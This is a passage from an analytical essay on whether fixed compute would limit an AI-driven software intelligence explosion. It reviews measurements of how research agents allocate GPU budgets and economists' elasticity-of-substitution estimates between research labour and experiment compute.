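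Across nine tasks and eight models, 52% of GPU time went to needed work, 22% went to unneeded work, and 26% was idle. These shares overstate ordinary waste because of how the researchers selected the tasks. The instructions also did not mention time, so an agent might reasonably not have hurried. Even when the researchers asked two models to finish five of the tasks as fast as possible, the typical run still took 1.43 times as long as the comparison schedule.

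Telling the agents to keep every GPU busy didn't help much, and neither did giving them a program that starts waiting jobs automatically. The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 show why.

| Share of GPU time | No help | Told to keep GPUs busy | With a job scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle although a job was ready | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with no job to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
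| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Needed work (the remainder) | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

Both measures put idle chips to work, but much of the additional work was unneeded.

A more elaborate harness helped much more. It requires the agent to plan its experiments and state the purpose of every job. Jobs that need a lot of compute run only after a candidate has passed smaller checks that could rule it out. A program then runs the plan and calls the agent only when a result needs judging. In a comparison of ways to compress a language model's working memory, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 9.7 hours without help because it launched all 40 evaluations. With the harness, it rejected six candidates within half an hour and finished in 4.5 hours.

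Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the time beyond the comparison schedules. It removed about 90% for the three Claude models but only 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers had tuned it on the same nine tasks, so it may help less elsewhere. They also tested only jobs that were known in advance, but in real research, agents often think of the next experiment after seeing the last result.

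The remaining delays came mostly from two tasks. In one, the agent could stop once the evidence was strong enough, which took 24 of 49 training runs in the comparison schedule. But only 27 of 48 plans included an early check of the results, and 17 of the agent's attempts without one went through all 49 training runs. In the other task, one evaluation took 8.1 hours and had to start immediately to avoid a delay. Every plan underestimated how long it would take, and a flaw in the program made the delay worse.

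### Judgment and execution

An agent can waste compute by choosing the wrong experiment or by running the right one badly. Researchers can separate these failures by holding one part of the work constant and observing the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues told a GPT-5 agent which method to use, and it still failed, which suggests that it executed the method poorly.

In *ComputeWise*, agents mostly ran their jobs efficiently. On the six tasks where some jobs were unneeded, they typically took only 5% longer than the best schedule for the jobs they launched, but 46% longer than the best schedule for the jobs the question required. The two figures use slightly different end points, but they suggest that agents lost more time to unneeded jobs than to poor scheduling.

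Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division in longer projects. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, plus GPU time.

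The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and people had to fix only one software bug. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers gave the agents' papers overall scores of only 2 and 1 out of 6.

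They objected mainly to the agent's choice of data and experiments. On the personas question, the agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one after five hours, when a quick test gave fairly positive results. On the other question, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a researcher who drops every idea after one failed test discards 70% of the good ones. The agent had more than 100 hours left to run better tests, but it instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

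AI reviewers in the agents' own review rounds criticised the hand-picked data and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

The Opus agents left much of their budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one project with different software, made the opposite mistake. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and began to scale up a solution only after most of the money was gone.

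This is good evidence of poor research judgment, but weaker evidence about how agents allocate scarce resources, because the Opus agents never ran short of them. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if stopping would have been wiser. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disagree with each other about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon a first conclusion.

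### From a small budget to a large one

An agent that allocates a small compute budget well might also allocate a large one well, because the decision has the same structure at both scales. There are more ideas than the budget can test, and small tests predict the results of large ones imperfectly. In the example with 100 ideas, multiplying every compute figure by a million would not change the best plan.

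The best plan stays the same only if small tests remain equally reliable. The smallest model in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues has about a seventh of the full model's parameters. With tokens reduced in proportion, testing it takes 1/46 of the compute of a full run. Grok 4's training run used 14 million times as much compute as one GPU provides in a day. An agent that has learned to rely on small runs when the full run is 46 times larger may rely on them far too much when it is millions of times larger.

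An agent that can run 20 tests a day soon learns when its small runs are misleading, but a laboratory has fewer chances to find out because it completes only a few frontier training runs a year. The procedure in *Predictable Scaling* relies on past changes whose full-size effects are known, and these are rare at the frontier. Repeating an experiment at that scale to rule out luck also takes too much compute.

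Mistakes also waste more compute in larger experiments. When Claude Opus 5.5 took 15 hours longer than necessary on four GPUs, it wasted 60 GPU-hours. A badly chosen experiment using 1% of Grok 4's training compute would waste 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about $7 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But a laboratory could justify much more planning before such an experiment, since spending $70,000 on agents to criticise the plan would add only 1% to the cost.

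Some problems, such as frequent hardware failures or a shortage of high-quality text, appear only in large runs, and an agent that allocates compute well in small experiments may not anticipate them. *Active Budget Allocation* argues that its method should work at any scale, because the method assumes only that loss falls steadily during training and that models of different sizes behave similarly. But the paper tests it only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

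Success on one small task does not even carry over reliably to another. In *ComputeWise*, GPT-6 Astra matched the comparison schedule when choosing a compression method, but took about twice as long as the schedule in all three attempts at deciding when to stop. If skill varies this much between two four-GPU tasks, a good average on small budgets is weak evidence of skill with a large one. Poor allocation on small budgets is stronger evidence, because an agent that keeps training candidates after the evidence has ruled them out would probably do the same with more GPUs unless its harness prevented it.

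There is almost no evidence from large budgets. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four frontier laboratories. METR saw no sign that any of the four let agents make budget decisions or choose research topics.

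## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed compute

If agents learn to choose experiments well, a laboratory could have thousands of times as much research labour as its human staff provides, but it would still have the same chips. The compute objection to a software intelligence explosion is that most of this labour would do little good. Researchers usually can't tell in advance whether an idea will improve a model, so they have to test it, which takes compute. More labour gets more out of each experiment, but only until the experiments are about as good as they can be. Researchers also find the easiest improvements first, so each improvement tends to take more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

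### A formula with a speed limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, makes the objection precise with a formula that economists normally use to predict output from labour and machinery:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^(*r*) + (1 − *a*) × *L*^(*r*)]^(1/*r*)

For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. Each equals 1 today, so *Y* = 2 means progress at twice today's pace. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. At today's levels, 1% more compute raises the pace by *a*%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − *a*)%.

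The exponent *r* determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists more often report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which follows from it:

σ = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If σ is 0.7 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 7% more compute per worker. The two inputs are complements when *r* is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes when *r* is positive (σ above 1). At *r* = 0, the formula becomes *K*^(*a*) × *L*^(1 − *a*).

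If the inputs are complements, there is a limit to what labour can do alone. Forethought sets *a* to 0.5 and keeps *K* at 1. For a negative *r*, *L*^(*r*) is the same as 1/*L*^(|*r*|), which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. In the end only the compute term is left, and the pace approaches

*Y* = 0.5^(1/*r*) = 2^(1/|*r*|).

The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's for several values of *r*.

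| *r* | σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

With a hundred times the labour, the choice between *r* = −0.4 and *r* = −0.2 makes a modest difference, 3.9 against 6.0. The difference becomes much larger as labour increases further. Higher ceilings also take far more labour to approach. To reach half the ceiling, a laboratory would need about 17 times today's labour at *r* = −0.4, 14,000 times at −0.2, and 280 billion times at −0.1.

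These ceilings assume that improvements stay as easy to find as they are today. Whitfill and Wu drop that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper with nearly the same title as Forethought's note. They treat *Y* as research effort, and in their model algorithmic efficiency *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*A*^(φ − 1) × *Y*^(λ).

If φ is below 1, growth slows as *A* rises, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

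For illustration, suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Growth per unit of research effort then falls with the square root of software efficiency. At *r* = −0.4, even unlimited labour raises research effort only 5.7-fold, which is the square root of 32, so growth is back at today's rate or below it by the time software is 32 times as efficient. At *r* = −0.2, this happens by the time software is 1,024 times as efficient. In both cases, any acceleration is temporary. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion requires a φ above 1, which they find fairly implausible because a constant human staff could then cause an explosion too.

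### An estimate from American factories

The height of the ceiling depends on *r*, and nobody has measured *r* well for AI research. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, for example, support opposite conclusions.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from early 2025, uses an estimate from manufacturing instead. It starts from earlier work in which Epoch AI judged an explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, then argues that experiments matter too. Among the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both at three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that this pattern doesn't show how far labour could replace compute.

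To fill that gap, Epoch AI uses a figure from US manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital (mainly machinery and buildings) is about 0.7. It argues that if AI research is similar, any acceleration would end before software had become ten times as efficient.

A σ of 0.7 corresponds to an *r* of −0.43 and a ceiling of about five times today's pace. Epoch AI doesn't show how it gets from that ceiling to a less than tenfold gain in efficiency, and Forethought could not trace the step. One possible route is to set φ to 0 and λ to 1 in Whitfill and Wu's model. Growth would then return to today's rate once efficiency had risen fivefold. But with a φ of 0.5, that would happen at about 25-fold, so the claim of a less than tenfold gain depends on how fast ideas get harder to find as well as on σ.

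Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and language models have taken over much of the programming in research, yet research hasn't sped up dramatically. This suggests that coding and other research work are complements, but it is only indirect evidence about whether labour and experiments are. Epoch AI rates all this evidence as low quality and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but still considers an explosion unlikely by default.

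The manufacturing figure comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which found that σ had stayed at about 0.7 since 1970. The journal version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and finds a slight decline. Oberfield and Raval used census data on American factories and the fact that wages differ across the country, while machinery costs roughly the same everywhere. Factories in high-wage areas use more machinery per worker, and the size of that difference implies a σ of about 0.3 to 0.5 for a single factory. The figure for the whole sector is higher because rising wages also shift business from factories that need many workers to factories that need few.

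At the lower end of the new range, the ceiling would be only twice today's pace. The newer results therefore somewhat strengthen Epoch AI's argument, if a factory is a fair model for an AI laboratory.

### How far an AI laboratory resembles a factory

Forethought argues that σ is probably higher in AI research, partly because most estimates measure how firms respond within about a year, before they can reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and a σ of 1 describes long-run economic growth fairly well. A company might need decades to reorganise in this way, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

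This objection applies less to the manufacturing figure than to many others. The wage differences that Oberfield and Raval used were persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so factories had many years to adapt. When they followed individual factories over time, they estimated a σ of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. More time made substitution easier, as Forethought would expect, but σ stayed far below 1.

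However, the factories could use only technology that already existed. Oberfield and Raval show that if high wages also lead inventors to develop labour-saving technology, the long-run σ lies between their estimate and 1. Forethought can therefore reasonably argue for an *r* close to 0, which would put the ceiling very high. But this mechanism cannot make *r* positive, so it is not evidence that labour and compute would become substitutes.

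Forethought's objection to the extrapolation is stronger. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while an explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. Oberfield and Raval's method supports this objection. They don't assume or derive a production formula for manufacturing as a whole. Their σ describes how the sector would respond to a small change in prices, and nothing in their data shows that it would stay the same with 100,000 times as much labour.

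But σ could also turn out lower at that distance. Once researchers have designed the best experiments their chips can run, further labour might add nothing, and the true ceiling would then be lower than the formula predicts. The objection is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but it isn't evidence that σ is higher.

The economic estimates also capture only the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster, though eight guesses are weak evidence. If that is right, an *r* of −0.4 with equal weights must be wrong, because under those assumptions even unlimited labour can't speed up progress more than 5.7-fold.

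Smarter researchers don't automatically get past the ceiling either. If one brilliant researcher does the work of ten ordinary ones, the formula can count that person as ten units of labour, and the ceiling stays where it was. It rises only if better researchers learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as adding compute. If they learned twice as much from each one, the ceiling would double. Skill at choosing and designing experiments therefore matters most, and agents have so far shown little of it on small budgets. Faster thinking has a similar weakness, since it doesn't make training runs finish sooner.

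Finally, Forethought finds many of the implied ceilings implausibly low. The economic estimates it considers put *r* between about −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a maximum pace of roughly 2 to 100 times today's. Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible and even one below 30 somewhat implausible, which would rule out most of that range of *r*. It argues that abundant labour could help AI research in far more ways than it could help a washing-machine factory. Examples include finding better ideas, running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every piece of software.

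The savings measured so far fall short of tenfold. Perfect code would have made the pretraining of Olmo 3 about 3.2 times as fast, and the typical agent in *ComputeWise* took 1.44 times as long as a careful schedule. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 4.6, though they come from very different settings and may not combine this way. Researchers would need another factor of 2.2 from better ideas and better experiments to reach tenfold savings, and a factor of 6.5 to reach thirtyfold. A factor of 2.2 seems quite achievable for researchers much better than today's, but whether they could reach 6.5 is a guess.

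Forethought concludes that *r* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It expects compute to have little effect in the early stages of an explosion, when total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times what people contribute. This holds at the lower end of that labour range, since ten times the labour gives a pace of 2.8 at *r* = −0.2 and 3.2 at *r* = 0. But the gap is large with 1,000 times the labour, when the pace is about 10 at *r* = −0.2 and 32 at *r* = 0.

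Forethought also very tentatively puts the chance of a very large explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines this as a rise of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year without more hardware.

At the three- to fourfold yearly progress that Epoch AI reports, software would take 8 to 10.5 years to become 100,000 times as efficient. Doing it in one year would require an average pace 8 to 10.5 times today's. If *r* is −0.4, no amount of research labour would be enough. If *r* is −0.2, it would take 350 to 1,000 times today's labour, even if ideas got no harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, as in the earlier example where φ is 0.5, growth falls to today's rate or below by the time software is 1,024 times as efficient. The remaining hundredfold improvement alone would then take more than three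 years.

An *r* of −0.2 is therefore not enough for an explosion of this size. One could still happen if *r* were closer to 0 and the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly, or if *K* could grow without new chips. Forethought argues that *K* can grow this way because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. It also argues that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments.

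### Whether labour or compute is scarcer today

The ceiling depends on the weight *a* as much as on *r*. For any *a*, it is (1/*a*)^(1/|*r*|).

| Weight on compute, *a* | Ceiling at *r* = −0.4 | Ceiling at *r* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 412 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

A published comment on Forethought's note illustrates this dependence with an imaginary company that has today's chips but only one fairly slow researcher. Someone there could set *a* to 0.5 and *r* to −0.4 and conclude that even billions of brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. But real laboratories with the same chips must already make progress far more than six times as fast as this one researcher.

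The formula can handle this case, but only with a different *a*. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 equally good researchers, *a* is 0.5 and *r* is −0.4. If 999 of them leave, labour becomes so scarce that *a* falls to about 0.06. The ceiling is then about 1,200 times the remaining researcher's pace. Rehiring the other 999 would raise the pace by a factor of about 200, and unlimited further labour would raise it by another factor of 5.7.

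Setting *a* to 0.5 therefore assumes that labour and compute are equally scarce today. Davidson replies to the comment that this is roughly right, because laboratories pay very high salaries for good researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute. This shows that both inputs are valuable, but not that they are equally so. For a laboratory that spends its budget efficiently, *a* equals compute's share of research spending, which outsiders don't know. If that share were 70%, the ceiling at *r* = −0.2 would fall from 32 to 5.9.

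The comment also argues from history against strong complementarity between labour and compute. In the 13 years to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while labour at the frontier grew by only three or four. If the two are strong complements and are in balance today, extra labour must have added almost nothing at the start of that period. With *r* = −0.4 and labour growth of three and a half orders of magnitude, 1% more research labour in 2012 would have raised the pace of progress by less than 0.02%. That is hard to believe, because 2012 was the year of AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current boom in neural networks. At *r* = −0.2, the figure is about 0.1%, which is still low but less implausible.

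Davidson found this a compelling argument against strong complementarity in the simple formula, but less compelling if *K* stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown far less than total compute. Looking at quantities alone can also be misleading, because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the same years, so laboratories would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements.

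### Running AI researchers on the same chips

The ceilings in Forethought's note apply when labour grows and experiment compute stays the same. Human researchers can join a laboratory without taking any of its chips, but AI researchers need inference compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labour is

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*_inf / *c*,

where *H* is human labour, *K*_inf is the compute for running AI researchers, and *c* is the compute that one of them needs at the start. With a fixed *K*_inf, the number of AI researchers grows only as algorithms become more efficient. Whitfill and Wu keep this compute separate from the compute for experiments, but a laboratory can move chips from one use to the other.

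The production formula can give a rough estimate of that trade-off. Suppose agents running on all of a laboratory's research chips would do *b* times as much work as its whole human staff. Giving agents a fraction *x* of the chips leaves *K* = 1 − *x* for experiments and raises labour to *L* = 1 + *bx*, where the human staff counts as 1. For *a* = 0.5, the following choices of *x* give the fastest progress.

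| *b* | *r* | Best share of chips for agents | Pace with that share | Pace if agents needed no chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.4 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 100 | −0.2 | 31% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | −0.4 | 7% | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | −0.2 | 18% | 9.9 | 15 |

Agents and experiments compete for chips, which reduces the gain considerably when agents need a lot of compute. Running too many agents can even slow a laboratory's progress. With *b* = 100 and *r* = −0.4, giving agents 90% of the chips would cut progress to about half of today's pace, because so little compute would be left for experiments.

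Running AI agents uses chips that could run experiments, but this problem shrinks as agents become more efficient. If labour and compute are complements, the best response to more efficient agents is to give them a smaller share of the chips and use the rest for experiments. The projection in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is consistent with this. It gives AI researchers only 13% to 22% of the compute it divides between them and experiments.

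The need for chips also weakens a thought experiment in the Forethought note, in which infinitely many AI researchers replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would show that labour can in principle replace compute completely, though Forethought says the scenario is obviously infeasible. But AI researchers could not save compute this way even in principle, because a language model uses far more computation to work through a sum than a chip needs to calculate it directly.

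Nobody has yet built this trade-off into a full model of an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. In its model, AI speeds up research through capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

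An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures this by how many times each doubles when total past research doubles, and growth accelerates only if both numbers are above 1. He counts capability as doubling when the most research that the laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour doubles. He estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both numbers exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the estimates of efficiency progress alone differ by a factor of ten.

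Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 describes how well one research task can replace another. Although it is similar to the manufacturing figure, it doesn't measure how well labour can replace experiments, because the model doesn't include experiment compute. Tadepalli names this as a major limitation and leaves the division of compute between its uses to future research. His 49% therefore applies to a laboratory that never runs short of experiments.

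Such a shortage could greatly reduce the benefit of more efficient agents. In the table above, raising *b* from 100 to 10,000 means the same chips do a hundred times as much research work. At *r* = −0.4, that increases the pace of progress only from 2.5 to 4.4 times today's.

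## Whether progress needs experiments near frontier size

The production formula measures experiment compute in FLOP. But a laboratory can use the same FLOP for a million tiny experiments or a few hundred large ones, and the tiny ones may reveal little about a frontier model. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, research is limited by how many of them a laboratory can run. That number falls whenever frontier training runs grow faster than the laboratory's research compute.

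The first published estimate of σ from AI laboratories themselves, by Whitfill and Wu, depends entirely on this distinction.

### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how laboratories responded to changing prices. If a laboratory minimises its costs, its research compute *K*, its staff *H*, the wage *w* and the price of compute *p* satisfy

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant.

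When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the laboratory uses σ% more compute per employee.

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. These periods add up to 25 company-years, but the regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements give reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and job postings and salary websites fill the gaps. Whitfill and Wu base the price of compute on rental rates for the GPUs that each company was probably using. Training compute is the total in Epoch AI's database for the models a company released that year.

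A second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. These need more compute as frontier runs grow, so the equation also includes training compute, *T*:

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + (1 − σ) × ln(*T*) + constant.

The table shows both estimates of σ for the main sample and several checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
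|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages to isolate outside changes in pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements. Allowing for errors in the underlying data raises the standard errors of the main results to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments, which gives 95% ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The ranges don't overlap, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though standard errors from only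 four companies are unreliable.

The result for raw compute is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe all the checks as qualitatively similar, but a different price calculation lowers σ to 0.89, which makes labour and compute weak complements. That estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it is also compatible with weak substitutes. If it is right, and labour and compute have equal weights, unlimited labour could still speed up progress about 325-fold.

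### Why the same data give opposite answers

Both results can come from the same figures, as in this hypothetical example. Over ten years, the price of compute falls by 90% relative to wages. A laboratory's staff grows tenfold, while its research compute and the size of its frontier training run each grow 1,000-fold.

Compute per employee has risen 100-fold, while compute has become only ten times cheaper relative to wages. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, so labour and compute look like substitutes.

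An experiment at 1% of frontier size now needs 1,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The laboratory can run as many experiments as before, but it has ten times the staff, so the number per employee has fallen to a tenth. A tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold price rise implies a σ of 0.5. Labour and experiments now look like complements, because the laboratory kept paying for experiments even as they became far more expensive.

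The two results imply very different things about an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, φ describes how fast ideas get harder to find, λ allows for duplicated work, and *a* is the weight on compute. The last column uses invented values of 0.5 for φ, 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for *a*.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so growth explodes |
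| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − *a*) × λ > 1 | 0.9, so it does not |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so it does not |

The difference also matters long before any explosion. With equal weights and a σ of 2.58, a hundred times today's labour would speed up research about 35-fold. With a σ of zero, the extra labour wouldn't speed up research at all unless the laboratory also ran more experiments.

### How much smaller an experiment can be

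The number of near-frontier experiments depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict a frontier result. Whitfill and Wu define it as

*E* = *x* × *K*/*T*,

where *x* is the extrapolation factor. Suppose a laboratory has as much research compute as its frontier training run uses. If only full-size experiments are informative, *x* is 1 and the laboratory can run one experiment. If it can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of that size, *x* is 1,000 and it can run 1,000. The usual definition of a near-frontier experiment, 1% of a frontier run, corresponds to an *x* of 100.

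Small-compute tasks can be informative about frontier training only if *x* is far larger. A run like Grok 4's takes on the order of ten million GPU-days, so using a one-GPU-day experiment to predict its results means assuming an *x* of about ten million. In the next table, Grok 4 is the frontier run, and experiments get 35% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

| *x* | Size of the smallest informative experiment, in H100-days | Experiments a year |
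|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 million | 15 |
| 100 | 145,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 14,500 | 15,000 |
| 10 million | 1.45 | 150 million |

Nobody has measured *x*, and it probably differs between kinds of research. For example, the advantage of some new optimisers had already shrunk at model sizes just beyond what one GPU can train in a day. Davidson, replying to a comment on the Forethought note, suggests that researchers might learn nothing from an experiment a billionth the size of a frontier run. A billionth of Grok 4's training run would be about 20 minutes on one H100. A day-long task would be well above that, but the one-billionth figure is only an illustration.

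The estimates of σ don't help to determine *x*. As long as *x* stays the same, it affects only the constant in the equation, so the data fit an *x* of 1,000 as well as one of ten million. The size of *x* doesn't affect the condition for an explosion either. If the number of chips and *x* are both fixed, so is the number of experiments, and additional labour eventually stops helping.

But the size of *x* does affect whether experiments are likely to be scarce today. If *x* were ten million, a laboratory would almost certainly run short of researchers first, and agents that do well on small-compute tasks could make up the shortage.

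AI researchers might also raise *x* by extrapolating better than people do. If they could learn as much from experiments a tenth the size, the same chips could run ten times as many. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if *x* keeps rising as software improves. With the values of φ and λ above, *x* would have to rise by at least 54% each time software efficiency doubled.

That couldn't continue forever, because experiments would eventually be too small to be informative. But at that rate, a rise from 1,000 to ten million would cover about 21 doublings of efficiency, more than the 100,000-fold gain that Davidson uses to define a very large explosion. So far, agents have shown little sign of such skill, even when dividing small budgets between model sizes.

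### A scarce input fixed by assumption

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based only on the reported split of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The number of near-frontier experiments is then *x*/3 throughout. If *x* is 1,000, DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI in 2024 could each run 333 of them. In studying how laboratories substitute between staff and experiments, Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that this number never changed. They warn in a footnote that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

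The assumption also changes what the second equation measures. If *K* is always *T*/3, training compute appears on both sides. Rearranging gives an equation for headcount in which σ is the percentage by which headcount falls when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, with training compute held constant. The estimate of −0.10 means headcount hardly responded. That could be because experiments can't replace researchers, or because fast-growing companies hire as quickly as their funding allows, whatever the wage.

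The same problem weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ. But they calculate research compute from training compute, so random variation in one also appears in the other, and the estimate could change even if raw compute were the right input.

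The ratio of one third also conflicts with later evidence. Based on the spending shares in Denain and Wu (the same Wu), R&D spending outside final runs was 9.4 times the spending on final runs at OpenAI, 7.1 times at Z.ai and 3.4 times at MiniMax. These ratios are 10 to 28 times as large. They overstate experiment compute because they include synthetic data and unreleased models, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

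A wrong ratio would not bias the estimate if it were wrong by the same factor every year, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. The estimate is biased only if the ratio moved together with prices. Such ratios do appear to change. In the accounting of Olmo 3, the ratio of development to final training was about 4.6, compared with about 1 for earlier models with a simpler recipe.

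The study is therefore only weak evidence that near-frontier experiments limit research, and no better estimate has replaced it. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited its results as a range from perfect complements to substitutes.

### More efficient algorithms and more experiments

Davidson argues in a Forethought note that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of the same capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments at that capability level. According to an earlier Forethought report, past improvements in algorithms made experiments and training runs more efficient.

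If this is right, better software increases both inputs during an explosion, because more efficient agents do more research on the same chips and those chips also complete more experiments. If both inputs double whenever efficiency doubles, the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 for any σ, which is as easy to meet as if labour could replace compute.

But laboratories usually use better algorithms to train a more capable model, not to train the same model with less compute. If a frontier run uses 100 units of compute and a near-frontier experiment uses one, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes both models better but doesn't change how many of these experiments a laboratory can run. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their own measure, in which efficiency gains cancel out.

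A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its target capability fixed for a while. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years it could run nine times as many experiments at that level. It could also run AI researchers of today's quality with much less compute. But to build a more capable model, it would eventually have to apply its discoveries in a run nine times as large as the one it had been studying, and it would again face the problem of whether results transfer across scales.

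The compute savings may also be smaller for small experiments. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, after five years small experiments would be about 8 times as efficient and frontier runs about 98 times. Davidson's argument is therefore sound for a laboratory that holds its target fixed, but an estimate based on past efficiency gains at the frontier would probably overstate how many more experiments the laboratory could run.

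### Whether such experiments became rarer

Davidson's second reply is that algorithmic progress didn't slow when near-frontier experiments became scarcer. According to the Forethought note, training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments were a bottleneck, that drop should have slowed progress in algorithms.

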